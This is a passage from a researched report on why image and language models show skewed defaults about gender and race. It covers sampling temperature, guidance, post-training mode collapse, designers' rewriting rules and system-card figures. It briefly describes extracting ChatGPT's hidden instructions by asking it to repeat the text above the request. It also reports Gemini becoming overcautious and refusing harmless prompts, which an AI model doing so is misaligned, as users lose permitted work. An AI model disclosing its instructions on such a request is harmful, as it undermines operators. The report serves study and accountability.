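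Matching the captions did not remove all of the amplification for short prompts. An average of 4.35 points remained, and most of that came from particular wordings, with 1.11 points remaining for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". For example, 43% of attorneys were women with the first phrase, 9% with the second and 65% when the prompt put them "at work". The word "portrait" may call up official portraits of men, but Seshadri and colleagues did not test this. They also could not separate out the effect of the text encoder.

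Even after the comparison is corrected, someone who asks for an engineer still gets very few women. But the correction does suggest a different remedy, and Seshadri and colleagues propose rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people type. The pattern in web captions may not hold for models such as Lens, which was trained on captions generated by another model.

### Temperature

Software often does not sample from a model's distribution exactly as training left it. For text, the operator can set a temperature, T. The software raises the probability of each candidate token to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1:

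qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

Suppose the model gives "he" a probability of 70% and "she" 30%. At a temperature (T) of 1, the split stays 70/30. At T = 0.5, the software squares both probabilities, giving 0.49 and 0.09, and rescales them to total 100%, which makes the split about 84/16. At T = 0.2 the split is about 99/1, and as T approaches zero, the share of "he" approaches 100%. At T = 2 the split moves closer to even, at about 60/40. An even split stays even at any temperature.

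Operators lower the temperature to avoid unlikely tokens, which can derail a passage. Any resulting change in who appears is a side effect.

Temperature acts on single tokens, not on groups of people. Lowering it favours the most likely token, which often, but not always, belongs to the larger group. Suppose a model begins a story about a CEO by choosing among seven men's names, each with a probability of 10%, and one woman's name with a probability of 30%. At T = 1, men lead 70% of the stories. At T = 0.5, the men's names have a combined weight of 7 × 0.1² = 0.07 and the woman's name has a weight of 0.3² = 0.09, so women lead 56% of the stories. Near T = 0, women lead almost all of them.

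### Guidance

Image generators have a comparable control in the guidance value w, which exaggerates the difference that a prompt makes to the noise estimates. The method is called classifier-free guidance. One network learns to make estimates with and without a prompt, because the software hides some captions at random during training. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) gives the distribution that guidance implies. In the notation used here, it is

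p_w(x | c) ∝ p(x | c) × [p(x | c) / p(x)]^(w − 1),

where p(x) is the probability of a picture without any prompt. The ratio in brackets is large for pictures that the prompt makes much more likely than usual. With w = 1 the last factor disappears and the model samples from what it learned. Higher values produce pictures that fit the prompt better but vary less.

For example, suppose that only gender varies. Without guidance, the model draws men for 75% of CEO prompts and in 55% of its pictures of people when it has no prompt. With w = 3, men get a weight of 0.75 × (0.75/0.55)² = 1.395 and women get a weight of 0.25 × (0.25/0.45)² = 0.077. Men's share of the CEO pictures therefore rises from 75% to 1.395/(1.395 + 0.077), or about 95%. The next table adds a second, nearly balanced occupation.

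| Guidance (w) | Men, for a prompt that starts at 75% | Men, for a prompt that starts at 52% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (off) | 75% | 52% |
| 2 | 88% | 49% |
| 3 | 95% | 46% |
| 5 | 99% | 40% |

The share of men falls in the last column, although men start as a slight majority. Men make up 52% of the occupation but 55% of the people the model draws without a prompt, and guidance exaggerates that difference. In this idealised case, the direction of the change depends on whether the occupation's share of men is above or below the unprompted share, not on which group is larger.

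Real guidance only approximates the formula, because the software combines the two estimates separately at each level of noise, and sharpening a noisy distribution is not the same as adding noise to a sharpened one. *What does guidance do?* (2024) describes a simple example from earlier work in which guidance provably samples from a different distribution than the formula gives. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues solved a more complicated case exactly. They found that guidance magnifies the features that set a category apart and also pulls outputs towards a single picture, the one the model would produce if it started from zero noise. This pull is limited, so high guidance does not make every picture the same in their model. They saw both effects in large pretrained image models, but did not measure gender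 or race. The figures in the table show how amplification can arise and are not predictions for any product.

*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first measured this effect in a small model trained on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The digits stood for occupations and the colours for genders. The share of red rose in equal steps from 20% for one digit to 80% for another. With guidance off, the model's outputs were 2 points away from these shares. The gap widened as guidance increased, with about two thirds of the change coming between the two lowest settings. The prompts were the same labels used in training, so a mismatch between captions and prompts cannot explain the result. The model had learned the frequencies fairly accurately, and guidance exaggerated the imbalances.

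Kim and colleagues then tested three text-to-image models (Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2) on the prompt "A photo of the face of a", completed with each of 33 occupations, at five guidance values. In FLUX.2, the percentage of women for an occupation varied by 15.9 points on average between the values. At the most lopsided value for each occupation, the percentage was on average 44 points from an even split, equivalent to 94 people of one gender and 6 of the other. When the researchers changed only the unprompted estimate, to make guidance more neutral, the variation fell by nearly half, to 8.4 points, and the outputs moved 6.7 points closer to an even split on average.

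As in the idealised example, the direction of the change depended partly on the unprompted pictures. Kim and colleagues compared low and high guidance for 25 occupations, with four prompt wordings each. In FLUX.2, higher guidance raised the share of the majority gender in 96% of cases for occupations that employ mostly men, but in only 40% for those that employ mostly women. They attribute this difference to the model's unprompted estimate, which leans towards women. Higher guidance increased the share of women only in occupations where women already made up more than about 63% of the pictures at low guidance, and reduced it in the others. When the researchers shifted the unprompted estimate towards men, this threshold fell to 50%, and men's advantage shrank but did not disappear. Stable Diffusion 3 behaved similarly, with a threshold of 61%. Nobody outside the companies can check why the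 unprompted estimate leans towards women, because the training data are not public.

The results for race were less regular. In Stable Diffusion 3, higher guidance increased the majority group's share for authors but reduced it for singers and scientists. For photographers, the shares of two groups grew. With more than two groups, we cannot predict which will grow just by knowing which is largest.

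Sampling settings other than guidance also affect how lopsided the outputs are. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) kept the trained models fixed and varied how the software sampled from them. For models trained on small datasets with known imbalances, the outputs were less lopsided than the data at low guidance and more lopsided at high guidance. They also asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of denoising steps from 6 to 250. The share of pictures that matched the stereotype of a male lawyer ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and was higher with more steps, so women's share fell from about 5% to about 1%. An automatic score for picture quality stopped improving early on, while the imbalance kept growing. Roos and colleagues suspect that taking only a few large steps causes numerical errors that push some runs away from the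 most common kind of picture.

Seshadri and colleagues measured only 0.68 points of amplification when they used training captions as prompts. Kim and colleagues note that this study used a single guidance value, so it could not show how much guidance contributed. Sharpening can also affect one short prompt strongly while barely changing the average over many detailed ones. Suppose that 25 captions contain clues that make a woman 90% likely, and 75 contain clues that make a woman 5% likely. The average is about 26%. If sampling squares the odds, as a temperature of 0.5 does, the two groups move to about 99% and 0.3%, and the average is still 25%. A single bare prompt that starts at 26% would fall to 11%. The low amplification that Seshadri and colleagues found with detailed captions therefore does not show that amplification is also low for bare prompts.

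### Post-training and repeated answers

Temperature and guidance change how the software draws from a distribution, while post-training can narrow the distribution itself. Researchers call it mode collapse when a model gives its most likely answer almost every time instead of varying its answers in proportion to their probability.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this with explicit target proportions. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, giving one answer per call. In 200 separate calls at a temperature of 1, it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, the single answer switched to B, so the model was responding to the instruction and not just favouring a letter. Yet when they asked it to describe the distribution in one call,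 it gave 0.70 and 0.30.

The same thing happened when no bias was stated. When the researchers asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o returned 42 in 78% of calls. Five other families of post-trained models also returned certain numbers disproportionately often, though not all the same one.

Raising the temperature does not solve the problem. For some targets, the model's scores for its two most likely answers differed by more than 14 on a logarithmic scale, so the odds of the less likely answer were below one in a million. Jang and colleagues calculate that recovering a 70/30 split from such a gap would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

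To find out where the collapse comes from, the researchers compared base models with their post-trained versions. They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the target and actual shares. A perfect match gives 0, and always answering A when the target is 70/30 gives (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. The average error over five targets, including a fair coin and an even choice among five numbers, rose after post-training from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5, all with 7 or 8 billion weights. The base models were not reliable either, and all of them did badly on the uneven five-way targets. On the 70/30 target, however, Llama's error fell from 0.15 to 0.02 after post-training.

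OLMo 2's developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training, so Jang and colleagues could follow the error from stage to stage.

| Copy of OLMo 2 | What the latest stage trains on | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A large body of text | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Example answers to instructions | 0.321 |
| After direct preference optimisation | Pairs of answers, one marked as better | 0.411 |
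| After reinforcement learning | Tasks whose answers software can check | 0.442 |

The error grew at every stage. Because each stage started from the result of the one before, the table shows where the error accumulated but not what any stage would have done alone. Extra training in itself does not seem to be the cause. A version of Qwen2.5 that had extensive further pretraining, mostly to improve its programming, had an error of 0.168, slightly below its base model's 0.203 in the same comparison.

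The researchers also changed the weights directly, by adding varying amounts of the difference between the post-trained and base weights to the base model. For the first post-training stage of OLMo 2, the error rose from 0.236 with none of the difference added to 0.317 with all of it and 0.410 with 125% of it. Since only the weights changed, not the prompts, this is good evidence that the post-training update itself causes the narrowing in these models.

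Jang and colleagues used survey questions, which are closer than a stated 70/30 target to a prompt that leaves something open. They gave GPT-4o a description of a person, asked it to answer an opinion question as that person would, and repeated this 50 times for each of 100 combinations of person and question. In 57% of the combinations, it gave the same answer all 50 times. Real people who fit the same short description would disagree more often than that. The model was again better at estimating the distribution of answers than at reproducing it through repeated sampling. Across 100 questions, its single-call estimates of the population's answers were an average distance of 0.22 from the real survey results, compared with 0.46 when the researchers pooled its answers for 100 simulated people.

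One cause may be the way developers score answers. If a developer rewards each answer separately, and one answer scores slightly higher than the others, a model gets the most reward by giving that answer every time. Such a reward does not favour variety across calls. Jang and colleagues suggest scoring groups of answers instead, but they have not tested this.

Raters' tastes can add to the problem. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who compare answers prefer familiar text, even when it is no better. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of ratings, in which both answers had the same score for correctness. Raters tended to give a higher score for helpfulness to the answer that a base model considered more probable. The researchers described the reward as

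r = r_true + α ln p_base,

leaving out a noise term, where r_true is the real usefulness of an answer, p_base is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and both estimates were clearly above zero.

A common form of post-training maximises this reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, with a strength of β. For answers that are equally useful, the best solution is

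p_new ∝ p_base^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β.

This is the temperature formula again, with T = 1/γ. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and a 70/30 split becomes 84/16, just as it does at a temperature of 0.5. If α is three times β, then γ is 4 and the split becomes about 97/3. But this sharpening is built into the weights, so it remains even when the operator leaves the temperature at 1.

The idea that a preference for typical text also favours typical people is an inference. Suppose two stories about a CEO are equally good, but the base model assigns a higher probability to the one about a man. A preference for typical text would then favour that story, and post-training would raise the share of men even if no rater cared about the character's gender. But the raters in HelpSteer were not choosing between such stories, and real raters might have preferences about gender that counteract this effect.

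Much of the variety survives post-training and can be recovered. *Verbalized Sampling* tests a prompt that asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. In creative writing, this made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time, and recovered about 67% of the base model's diversity. This fits the finding by Jang and colleagues that a model can describe a distribution it cannot sample from. A lopsided default in a post-trained model therefore doesn't show that the model has learned only one possibility.

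Mode collapse also varies between models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some datasets, vary more than the people they are meant to imitate. It also cites work by Karouzos and colleagues in which some model families lost the most diversity during supervised fine-tuning and others during preference optimisation. Other models may therefore not show the steady growth in mode collapse seen through OLMo 2's stages.

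The evidence on post-training is weaker for defaults about people. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, for a love story about a nurse. The model usually wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. Even when the text began with a nurse "and his partner", the model sometimes went on to make the nurse a woman. Mode collapse could produce this kind of default, but the experiment did not include the base model for comparison, so it cannot show whether the default came from narrowing in post-training or from an imbalance that was already there.

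These post-training results all come from language models. The caption and guidance results come from image models, and the temperature formula applies to any model that picks tokens one at a time. The same incentive to repeat a high-scoring output exists for image models such as Lens, whose scoring model rated one picture at a time. Testing whether it has the same effect would require counting the people in an image model's outputs before and after post-training, while holding the guidance and the number of steps fixed.

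## Where do designers write rules about who is depicted?

A developer who finds a default too lopsided can write a rule to change it. The most explicit rules add words to the user's prompt or tell a language model how to rewrite it. Other rules are applied during training, where a written principle or a choice of examples changes the model's weights without leaving an instruction to find.

### Hidden words in DALL·E 2

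In April 2022, OpenAI gave a limited number of people access to its image generator DALL·E 2, and some of them reported biased images. On 18 July, OpenAI announced a technique to make pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". The technique was applied at the system level when a prompt described a person without giving a race or gender, as in OpenAI's example, "firefighter". In OpenAI's internal tests, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique as without it. OpenAI did not publish the starting figure, so the share could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

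The announcement did not explain how the technique worked, but users found out by leaving their prompts unfinished. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image* (2022) reports that when Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for "a person holding a sign that says", DALL·E 2 drew a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". A similar request for pixel art produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE", and one for a stick figure produced a man above the caption "BLACK MALE".

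Software had probably added the words to the end of the prompt, so that the model received "a person holding a sign that says black" and drew the last word on the sign. In an ordinary prompt, the extra word would have changed only the person. Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that generated images rarely contained coherent text unless it was in the prompt, which made coincidence unlikely. An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed that the company modified underspecified prompts. If a prompt described a generic person, the system added a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population".

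About half of the world's people are women, so this rule would make about half of CEO portraits show women if the software detected that the prompt was underspecified and the model followed the added word. The inherited association between "CEO" and men would reappear in images from any prompt that the software missed. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the technique "a sticking plaster" because it did not address the underlying social problem. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute objected to the secrecy, which made it hard for the public to assess how much bias the model had inherited.

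### Prompt rewriting in DALL·E 3

For its next image generator, OpenAI wrote the rule in ordinary English and had a language model carry it out. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT rewrote each request as a more detailed prompt and sent it to the image model. The rewriting was meant, among other things, to make pictures more interesting, remove the names of public figures and replace branded objects with generic ones. ChatGPT also specified attributes such as race and gender for the people depicted when the user had not.

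OpenAI strengthened this last part after a trial in which an early version mostly depicted people who were white, young and female. It changed ChatGPT's instructions so that rewritten prompts would describe more varied people. The company had also loosened a data filter that removed many pictures of women, but the new instructions were a direct choice about who should appear. OpenAI writes in the card that it "consciously" chose to show more diverse groups when the user didn't specify who should be in them. It tested whether the rewriter added race and gender to the right prompts, and in what proportions.

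OpenAI released a weaker version of the rule than the best one it had tested. On an internal score for how well the system matched the intended behaviour, the old instructions got 60.8 and the new ones 64.0. Passing the prompt through a second language model, trained for the task, raised the score to 77.1. OpenAI launched with only the new instructions, citing speed, performance and the user's experience, and so got about a fifth of the improvement that the best version offered. However, the score covers several tasks and is meaningful only for comparing versions.

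The rewriter also added people where they did not belong. It rewrote a prompt for tiny potato kings in a kingdom made of potatoes to include a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles. Describing one person could also change the rest of the picture. When a prompt described a guitarist as Asian but didn't specify the race of the violinist beside him, the violinist tended to look Asian too. Adding "Japanese" to the description of an old man reading in a park changed the park as well as the man.

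The system card does not quote the instructions, but *How ChatGPT has Been Prompted to Respect Safety, Fairness, and Copyright* (Conitzer and Leben, 2024) includes a version that Leben extracted in December 2023. Leben asked ChatGPT to repeat all the words above the request, and the reply included a rule about pictures of people. Under this rule, the model should state each person's descent and gender directly and not use the words "various" or "diverse". It should not give everyone in a given occupation the same gender or race. It should also use all descents with "EQUAL probability", with Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White given as examples.

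"Caucasian" and "White" usually refer to the same people, so a rewriter that chose evenly among the list's six examples would describe a third of people as white and nobody as East Asian. The target had also changed since 2022, from matching the world's population to equal shares. Conitzer and Leben use the example of Black doctors in the United States to show how much the choice of target matters. Giving each of the five racial groups in the US census an equal chance would make 20% of the depicted doctors Black. Matching the US population would make 14% of them Black, and matching the profession would make 6%.

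An instruction to use equal probabilities is also harder to carry out than the rule in DALL·E 2. Ordinary software can choose a word at random with fixed weights, but a language model may repeat its most likely answer, as GPT-4o did when Jang and colleagues asked it for a 70/30 split. Their test did not involve image prompts, but it is a reason to doubt that we can infer the shares the rule produced from its wording.

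A chatbot can make up text when someone asks for its instructions, so the extracted version needs support from elsewhere. Some comes from OpenAI's interface for programmers, which returned the rewritten prompt. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a developer's January 2024 post about requesting an image of a child named Kate cooking with friends. The rewritten prompt made the children Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern, and all five labels are in the list that Leben extracted. This is one user's report, but the match would be hard to explain if ChatGPT had invented the list. Popular AI also notes that OpenAI's current interface still rewrites image prompts automatically and returns the result in a field named "revised_prompt".

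A month after Leben extracted ChatGPT's instructions, Conitzer found that they no longer contained the rule. Deleting that paragraph was enough to visibly change pictures of basketball players and scientists, without retraining the image model. Conitzer and Leben could not establish why OpenAI had removed the rule.

### Gemini in February 2024

Google added image generation to its chatbot Gemini in early February 2024 and disabled the generation of images of people about three weeks later. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) mentions images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and an apparent refusal to depict white people. Writing for Google, Raghavan (2024) attributed the failure to two separate causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

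Google tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may not want to see only one ethnicity. But according to Google's Prabhakar Raghavan, the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". A prompt for a German soldier in 1943 doesn't state a race, but the date and the army make some races far more likely than others. A rule that only checks whether the prompt names a race would treat this soldier like the person walking the dog. Google may have made a mistake of this kind, but Raghavan does not say whether the tuning changed the model's weights, its instructions or the user's prompt.

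The other cause was that the model became much more cautious over time than Google intended, and it misclassified harmless prompts as sensitive and refused them. Raghavan says that Gemini should have followed explicit requests such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", and that Google did not want it to refuse to depict any particular group.

Google attributed the historical pictures to a rule that was too broad and the refusals to a side effect of caution, though to a user both could look like the result of a single rule against showing white people. Google has an interest in presenting both as mistakes, and it did not publish the instructions or training data that would let others check. Photographs of Nazi soldiers overwhelmingly show white men, so the generated pictures of those soldiers, at least, did not reproduce an inherited pattern. Something must have pushed the system away from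 its data, which fits Google's admission that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people.

A year later, OpenAI reported a test for this kind of error. It used prompts such as "The founding fathers", which don't state people's attributes but imply them through historical context. The people in the pictures had the expected attributes 92% of the time with DALL·E 3 and 97% with its successor, the image generation built into GPT-4o.

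### Rules trained into the weights

Developers can also train a model to follow written principles even when the text is not in the prompt. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its general-purpose Claude models to behave. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company has Claude write conversations in which the constitution might matter, write responses that fit it, and rank possible responses. Anthropic can then train later models on the results.

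A principle need not specify how often to depict different groups, but the examples used to teach it depict them in some proportion. Suppose a developer illustrates a principle about avoiding stereotypes with 100 stories about executives, 60 of them women. A model that reproduced these frequencies would make 60% of its executives women, even though nobody chose that figure. Examples written for another purpose can have the same effect. If most of the bosses in a set of stories about honesty are men, the model may also learn to depict most bosses as men. Training on written principles can therefore introduce new inherited patterns, especially if an earlier model with its own defaults wrote the examples.

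Askell and colleagues define default behaviours as how Claude behaves "absent other instructions". This definition covers much more than who appears in a story. For example, it also covers whether Claude will write violent fiction. Businesses that build products on Claude can change these defaults within Anthropic's limits, and can let their users change them too.

The constitution generally favours judgment over strict rules because rules often fail to cover every situation, and Gemini's historical pictures are a good example. But Askell and colleagues accept that rules are more transparent and predictable, and make violations easier to identify. Losing these advantages matters a lot for defaults about people. An outsider can check whether a model follows a rule requiring equal numbers of men and women by counting a few hundred portraits, but can't check whether it used good judgment that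 way.

They also warn that training a narrow behaviour can have broad effects. A model trained always to recommend professional help for emotional topics, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user. A rigid rule about who appears in stories could similarly affect other behaviour, but this is speculation, because their example doesn't involve demographic rules and they present the general point as their current understanding.

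OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a similar role for that company's models. OpenAI trains its models to follow the document but says the versions people use "do not yet fully reflect" it and the public text may omit some details. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that its framework for resolving conflicts between instructions also covers underspecified ones. The main concern there is how a model working on its own can fill in details without causing unwanted real-world effects. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists "Uphold fairness" among the rules. That phrase is compatible with many shares of women among fictional executives, including all three targets that Conitzer and Leben compare.

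Developers can also train a default directly, without writing a principle. In 2025, OpenAI said that it planned to make GPT-4o's pictures more balanced by adding more diverse examples to post-training. As a simplified example, if a model learned from 75 pictures of male CEOs and 25 of female CEOs, adding 50 pictures of female CEOs would move its default from 75% men to 50%. This training target is a designers' rule, but the weights would store it in the same way as a frequency nobody chose. A user who persuaded the system to reveal its instructions would find nothing about CEOs. To reverse the change, the developer would have to train the model again or override it with another rule.

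### What the system cards disclose

Companies often release a new model with a system card or model card that describes its tests and safeguards. The most detailed recent figures on defaults about people come from OpenAI's card for GPT-4o's image generation, published in March 2025. OpenAI generated 20 pictures for each underspecified prompt, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person". The results for prompts about individuals were as follows.

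| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| People shown as male | 86% | 79% |
| People shown as white | 90% | 67% |
| People shown with light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that produced more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |

The gender split was often more lopsided within single prompts than overall. If GPT-4o had drawn men at its overall rate of 79% for every prompt, all 20 people would have been the same gender for fewer than 1% of prompts. In fact, they were the same gender for 54%. So some prompts must have produced almost only men, and others probably produced almost only women.

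OpenAI's measure of balance supports this reading. It used Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of each gender. H is 0 when everyone has the same gender and 1 for an even split. A 79/21 split has an entropy of 0.74, but the card reports 0.27 for GPT-4o. If that figure is an average over prompts, as the description suggests, it corresponds to a split of about 95/5 for a typical prompt. Race had become much more varied between the two systems, while gender had changed less.

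The card also says that OpenAI wanted the model to fill in missing details in a way that fits the context and shows a relevant range of people, instead of always showing the most common group. OpenAI says that there is no single correct balance, and that it would eventually like the default to reflect each user's location. In 2022 it had described its goal in terms of the world's population, and its 2023 instruction specified equal probabilities. The new goal is more sensitive to context, but it includes no number that outsiders could test.

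Two later OpenAI cards give no figures on who appears by default: the *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, and the card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, published in September. Both focus on how well the systems block images that violate policy. Readers cannot tell from them whether the share of men has changed from 79%, or whether OpenAI added the more diverse training examples it had planned.

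Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) leave the same gap. They list general methods, including data filtering, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but don't link any of them to the people depicted. Their detailed results cover abilities such as editing pictures and rendering text. Google DeepMind recommends both models for "historically accurate scenes", but neither card reports a test like OpenAI's for historical errors. Its page for Gemini 3 Pro Image says that it evaluates "representation", so it has probably measured something that the cards omit. The lack of published figures is not evidence that OpenAI or Google has stopped writing rules.

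### How well instructions work

A written rule shows what a developer wanted, but the model may not follow it. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* with five image models and five occupations. They compared neutral prompts such as "A CEO in an office" with versions that explicitly asked for diversity. Each model generated ten pictures per prompt, and at least two people labelled the perceived gender and race in every picture. The racial shares count only people labelled Asian, Black or white. Six of the 25 combinations of model and occupation show how much the results varied.

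| Model | Occupation | Women, before and after | Asian/Black/white before (%) | Asian/Black/white after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | Software engineer | 0% → 43% | 30/0/70 | 33/33/33 |
| DALL·E 3 | CEO | 70% → 100% | 80/10/10 | 40/20/40 |
| Grok-2 Image | CEO | 0% → 100% | 10/0/90 | 50/20/30 |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | Nurse | 100% → 100% | 0/0/100 | 0/100/0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | Teacher | 100% → 100% | 0/0/100 | 100/0/0 |
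| FLUX.1-dev | Nurse | 100% → 100% | 10/0/90 | 17/0/83 |

FLUX drew a more varied group of software engineers, but the instruction barely changed its nurses. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo replaced ten white nurses with ten Black ones and ten white teachers with ten Asian ones, exchanging one uniform default for another. DALL·E 3 drew CEOs of more varied races but no longer drew any male CEOs. Raza and colleagues emphasise the differences between models, but the effect also depended on the occupation. In Grok-2's images, women went from none to all of the CEOs, but from none to only one in ten of the athletes.

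Ten pictures are enough to detect the largest changes. A move from no women to ten out of ten would almost never happen by chance, but smaller changes mean little. Even a set showing only women is uncertain evidence, because a model that drew women 75% of the time would produce ten women in about one in 18 sets. Raza and colleagues did not test for statistical significance and describe their study as a pilot.

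The overcorrection plausibly arises because each picture usually shows one person, who cannot be diverse alone. A model given the same instruction every time may therefore draw someone from a less expected group every time. DALL·E 2's rule avoided this problem because the software chose a new word for each picture, and some of those words would have been "male" or "white". The instruction that Leben extracted from ChatGPT likewise banned the word "diverse" and required a specific description of each person. Raza and colleagues did not compare these methods, so this explanation is untested.

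Their results for DALL·E 3 also conflict with OpenAI's. With neutral prompts, between 60% and 100% of the people it drew were Asian, depending on the occupation. OpenAI's 2025 card reports that 90% of the people the same model drew were white, and most were men, while its 2023 card describes a white, female default. The three tests used different prompts at different times, and Raza and colleagues used the programmers' interface, which OpenAI says sometimes had different safeguards from ChatGPT. A figure for DALL·E 3 therefore applies to a particular combination of model, instructions and interface at the time of the test.

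More recent commercial systems still link appearance to social status. In *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's GPT-5 Image mini and xAI's Grok-2 Image for portraits of people in 210 occupations, each from either a "high income family" or a "low income family". The prompts asked for a government identity card photo and did not mention race or skin colour. GPT-5 mini, a model that can interpret pictures, then rated the skin tone in 2,515 portraits on the ten-point Monk scale, which runs from lightest to darkest.

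Across the three systems, 96% of the high-income portraits fell in the lighter half of the scale, compared with 69% of the low-income ones. The gap was widest for GPT-5 Image mini, at 98% and 60%. Its low-income portraits were on average 1.6 points darker than its high-income ones; the difference was 1.5 points for Gemini and 0.8 for Grok-2. Each occupation appeared equally often with both incomes, so the choice of jobs cannot explain the difference. GPT-5 mini, which rated the portraits, was off by an average of 0.9 points on real photographs, while human volunteers were off by 1.5. Its errors would produce the gap only if they differed systematically between high-income and low-income portraits, for example because the systems lit them differently.

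Half of the prompts in this study were "controlled", which here means that they asked for a plain background, a neutral expression and no makeup. They did not mention diversity, so the study doesn't measure how well a diversity instruction works. The controlled portraits were slightly lighter overall, and the gap in skin tone between rich and poor families may have been smaller, but that difference in the gap could be due to chance. The study does provide evidence about the rules already in these systems. A rule that added a race at random to every prompt without one, regardless of the rest of the text, would give rich and poor families the same mix of skin tones. Either no such rule was active when Maurya and colleagues generated the portraits, or it did not override the association between income and skin colour.

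## Which patterns were neither copied from the data nor intended?

In 2022, while preparing DALL·E 2, OpenAI found that one of its safety measures increased the share of men in the model's pictures of chief executives. Nobody had written a rule about executives, and a model trained on the unaltered data had a milder imbalance.

### A filter for sexual and violent pictures

To keep DALL·E 2 from drawing graphic violence or sexual content, OpenAI trained classifiers to find such pictures and removed them from the training data. It set the classifiers to discard doubtful cases, reasoning that teaching a model something new later is easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the discarded pictures did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

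To check the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the full dataset and the other on the filtered one. For the prompt "a ceo", the first model drew more men than women, and the second drew almost only men. As in the pronoun-swapping experiments on language models, only the data differed. But the evidence here is weaker, because OpenAI published no counts and described these observations as anecdotal.

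The filters used only the pictures, so the captions gave a separate measure of what was removed. Filtering made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" 6% less frequent. OpenAI suggested two explanations for the difference. The original pictures may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may have flagged harmless pictures of women by mistake.

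Those drops are too small to explain the change in the pictures of executives. Suppose that 75 of every 100 pictures captioned "CEO" show men. Removing 6% of the men and 14% of the women leaves 70.5 men and 21.5 women, so the share of men rises only from 75% to 76.6%. To reach 97%, the filters would have had to remove about 91% of the women. They may have removed a larger share of women executives than of women in general, or guidance may have enlarged a small difference between the two models. OpenAI may also have looked at too few pictures to measure the change well.

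To correct this, OpenAI gave some of the surviving pictures more weight in training. It explained the idea with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If there are 100 pictures of each, a filter that removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs leaves 50 cats and 25 dogs. A model trained on the remainder would draw cats about two thirds of the time. Doubling the training loss for every dog picture has the same effect as showing each one twice, and it restores the even split.

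Real pictures are not sorted into groups like this, so OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate the weights. It trained this classifier on equal numbers of pictures from the full and filtered datasets to estimate the probability P that a given picture came from the full one. The picture's weight is P/(1 − P). In the example, dogs make up 1/2 of the full dataset and 1/3 of the filtered one, so for a dog P = (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6 and the weight is 1.5. For a cat, P = (1/2)/(1/2 + 2/3) = 3/7 and the weight is 0.75. With these weights, the 25 dogs count as 37.5 pictures, and so do the 50 cats.

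This classifier has to be fairly crude. OpenAI worried that a powerful one might learn exactly which pictures the filters discard. That would be a problem because filtering increases every surviving picture's share of the dataset by the same factor, so a perfect classifier would give all the survivors the same weight and correct nothing. A cruder one detects only that pictures of a broad kind, such as dogs, have become scarcer.

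When OpenAI trained the filtered model further with these weights, its outputs became much closer to the unfiltered model's on examples where the two had differed. In the weighted captions, one word's frequency fell by 1% and the other's rose by 1%, compared with the earlier drops of 14% and 6%. OpenAI mixes up "man" and "woman" when it repeats the earlier figures, so it is unclear which word rose.

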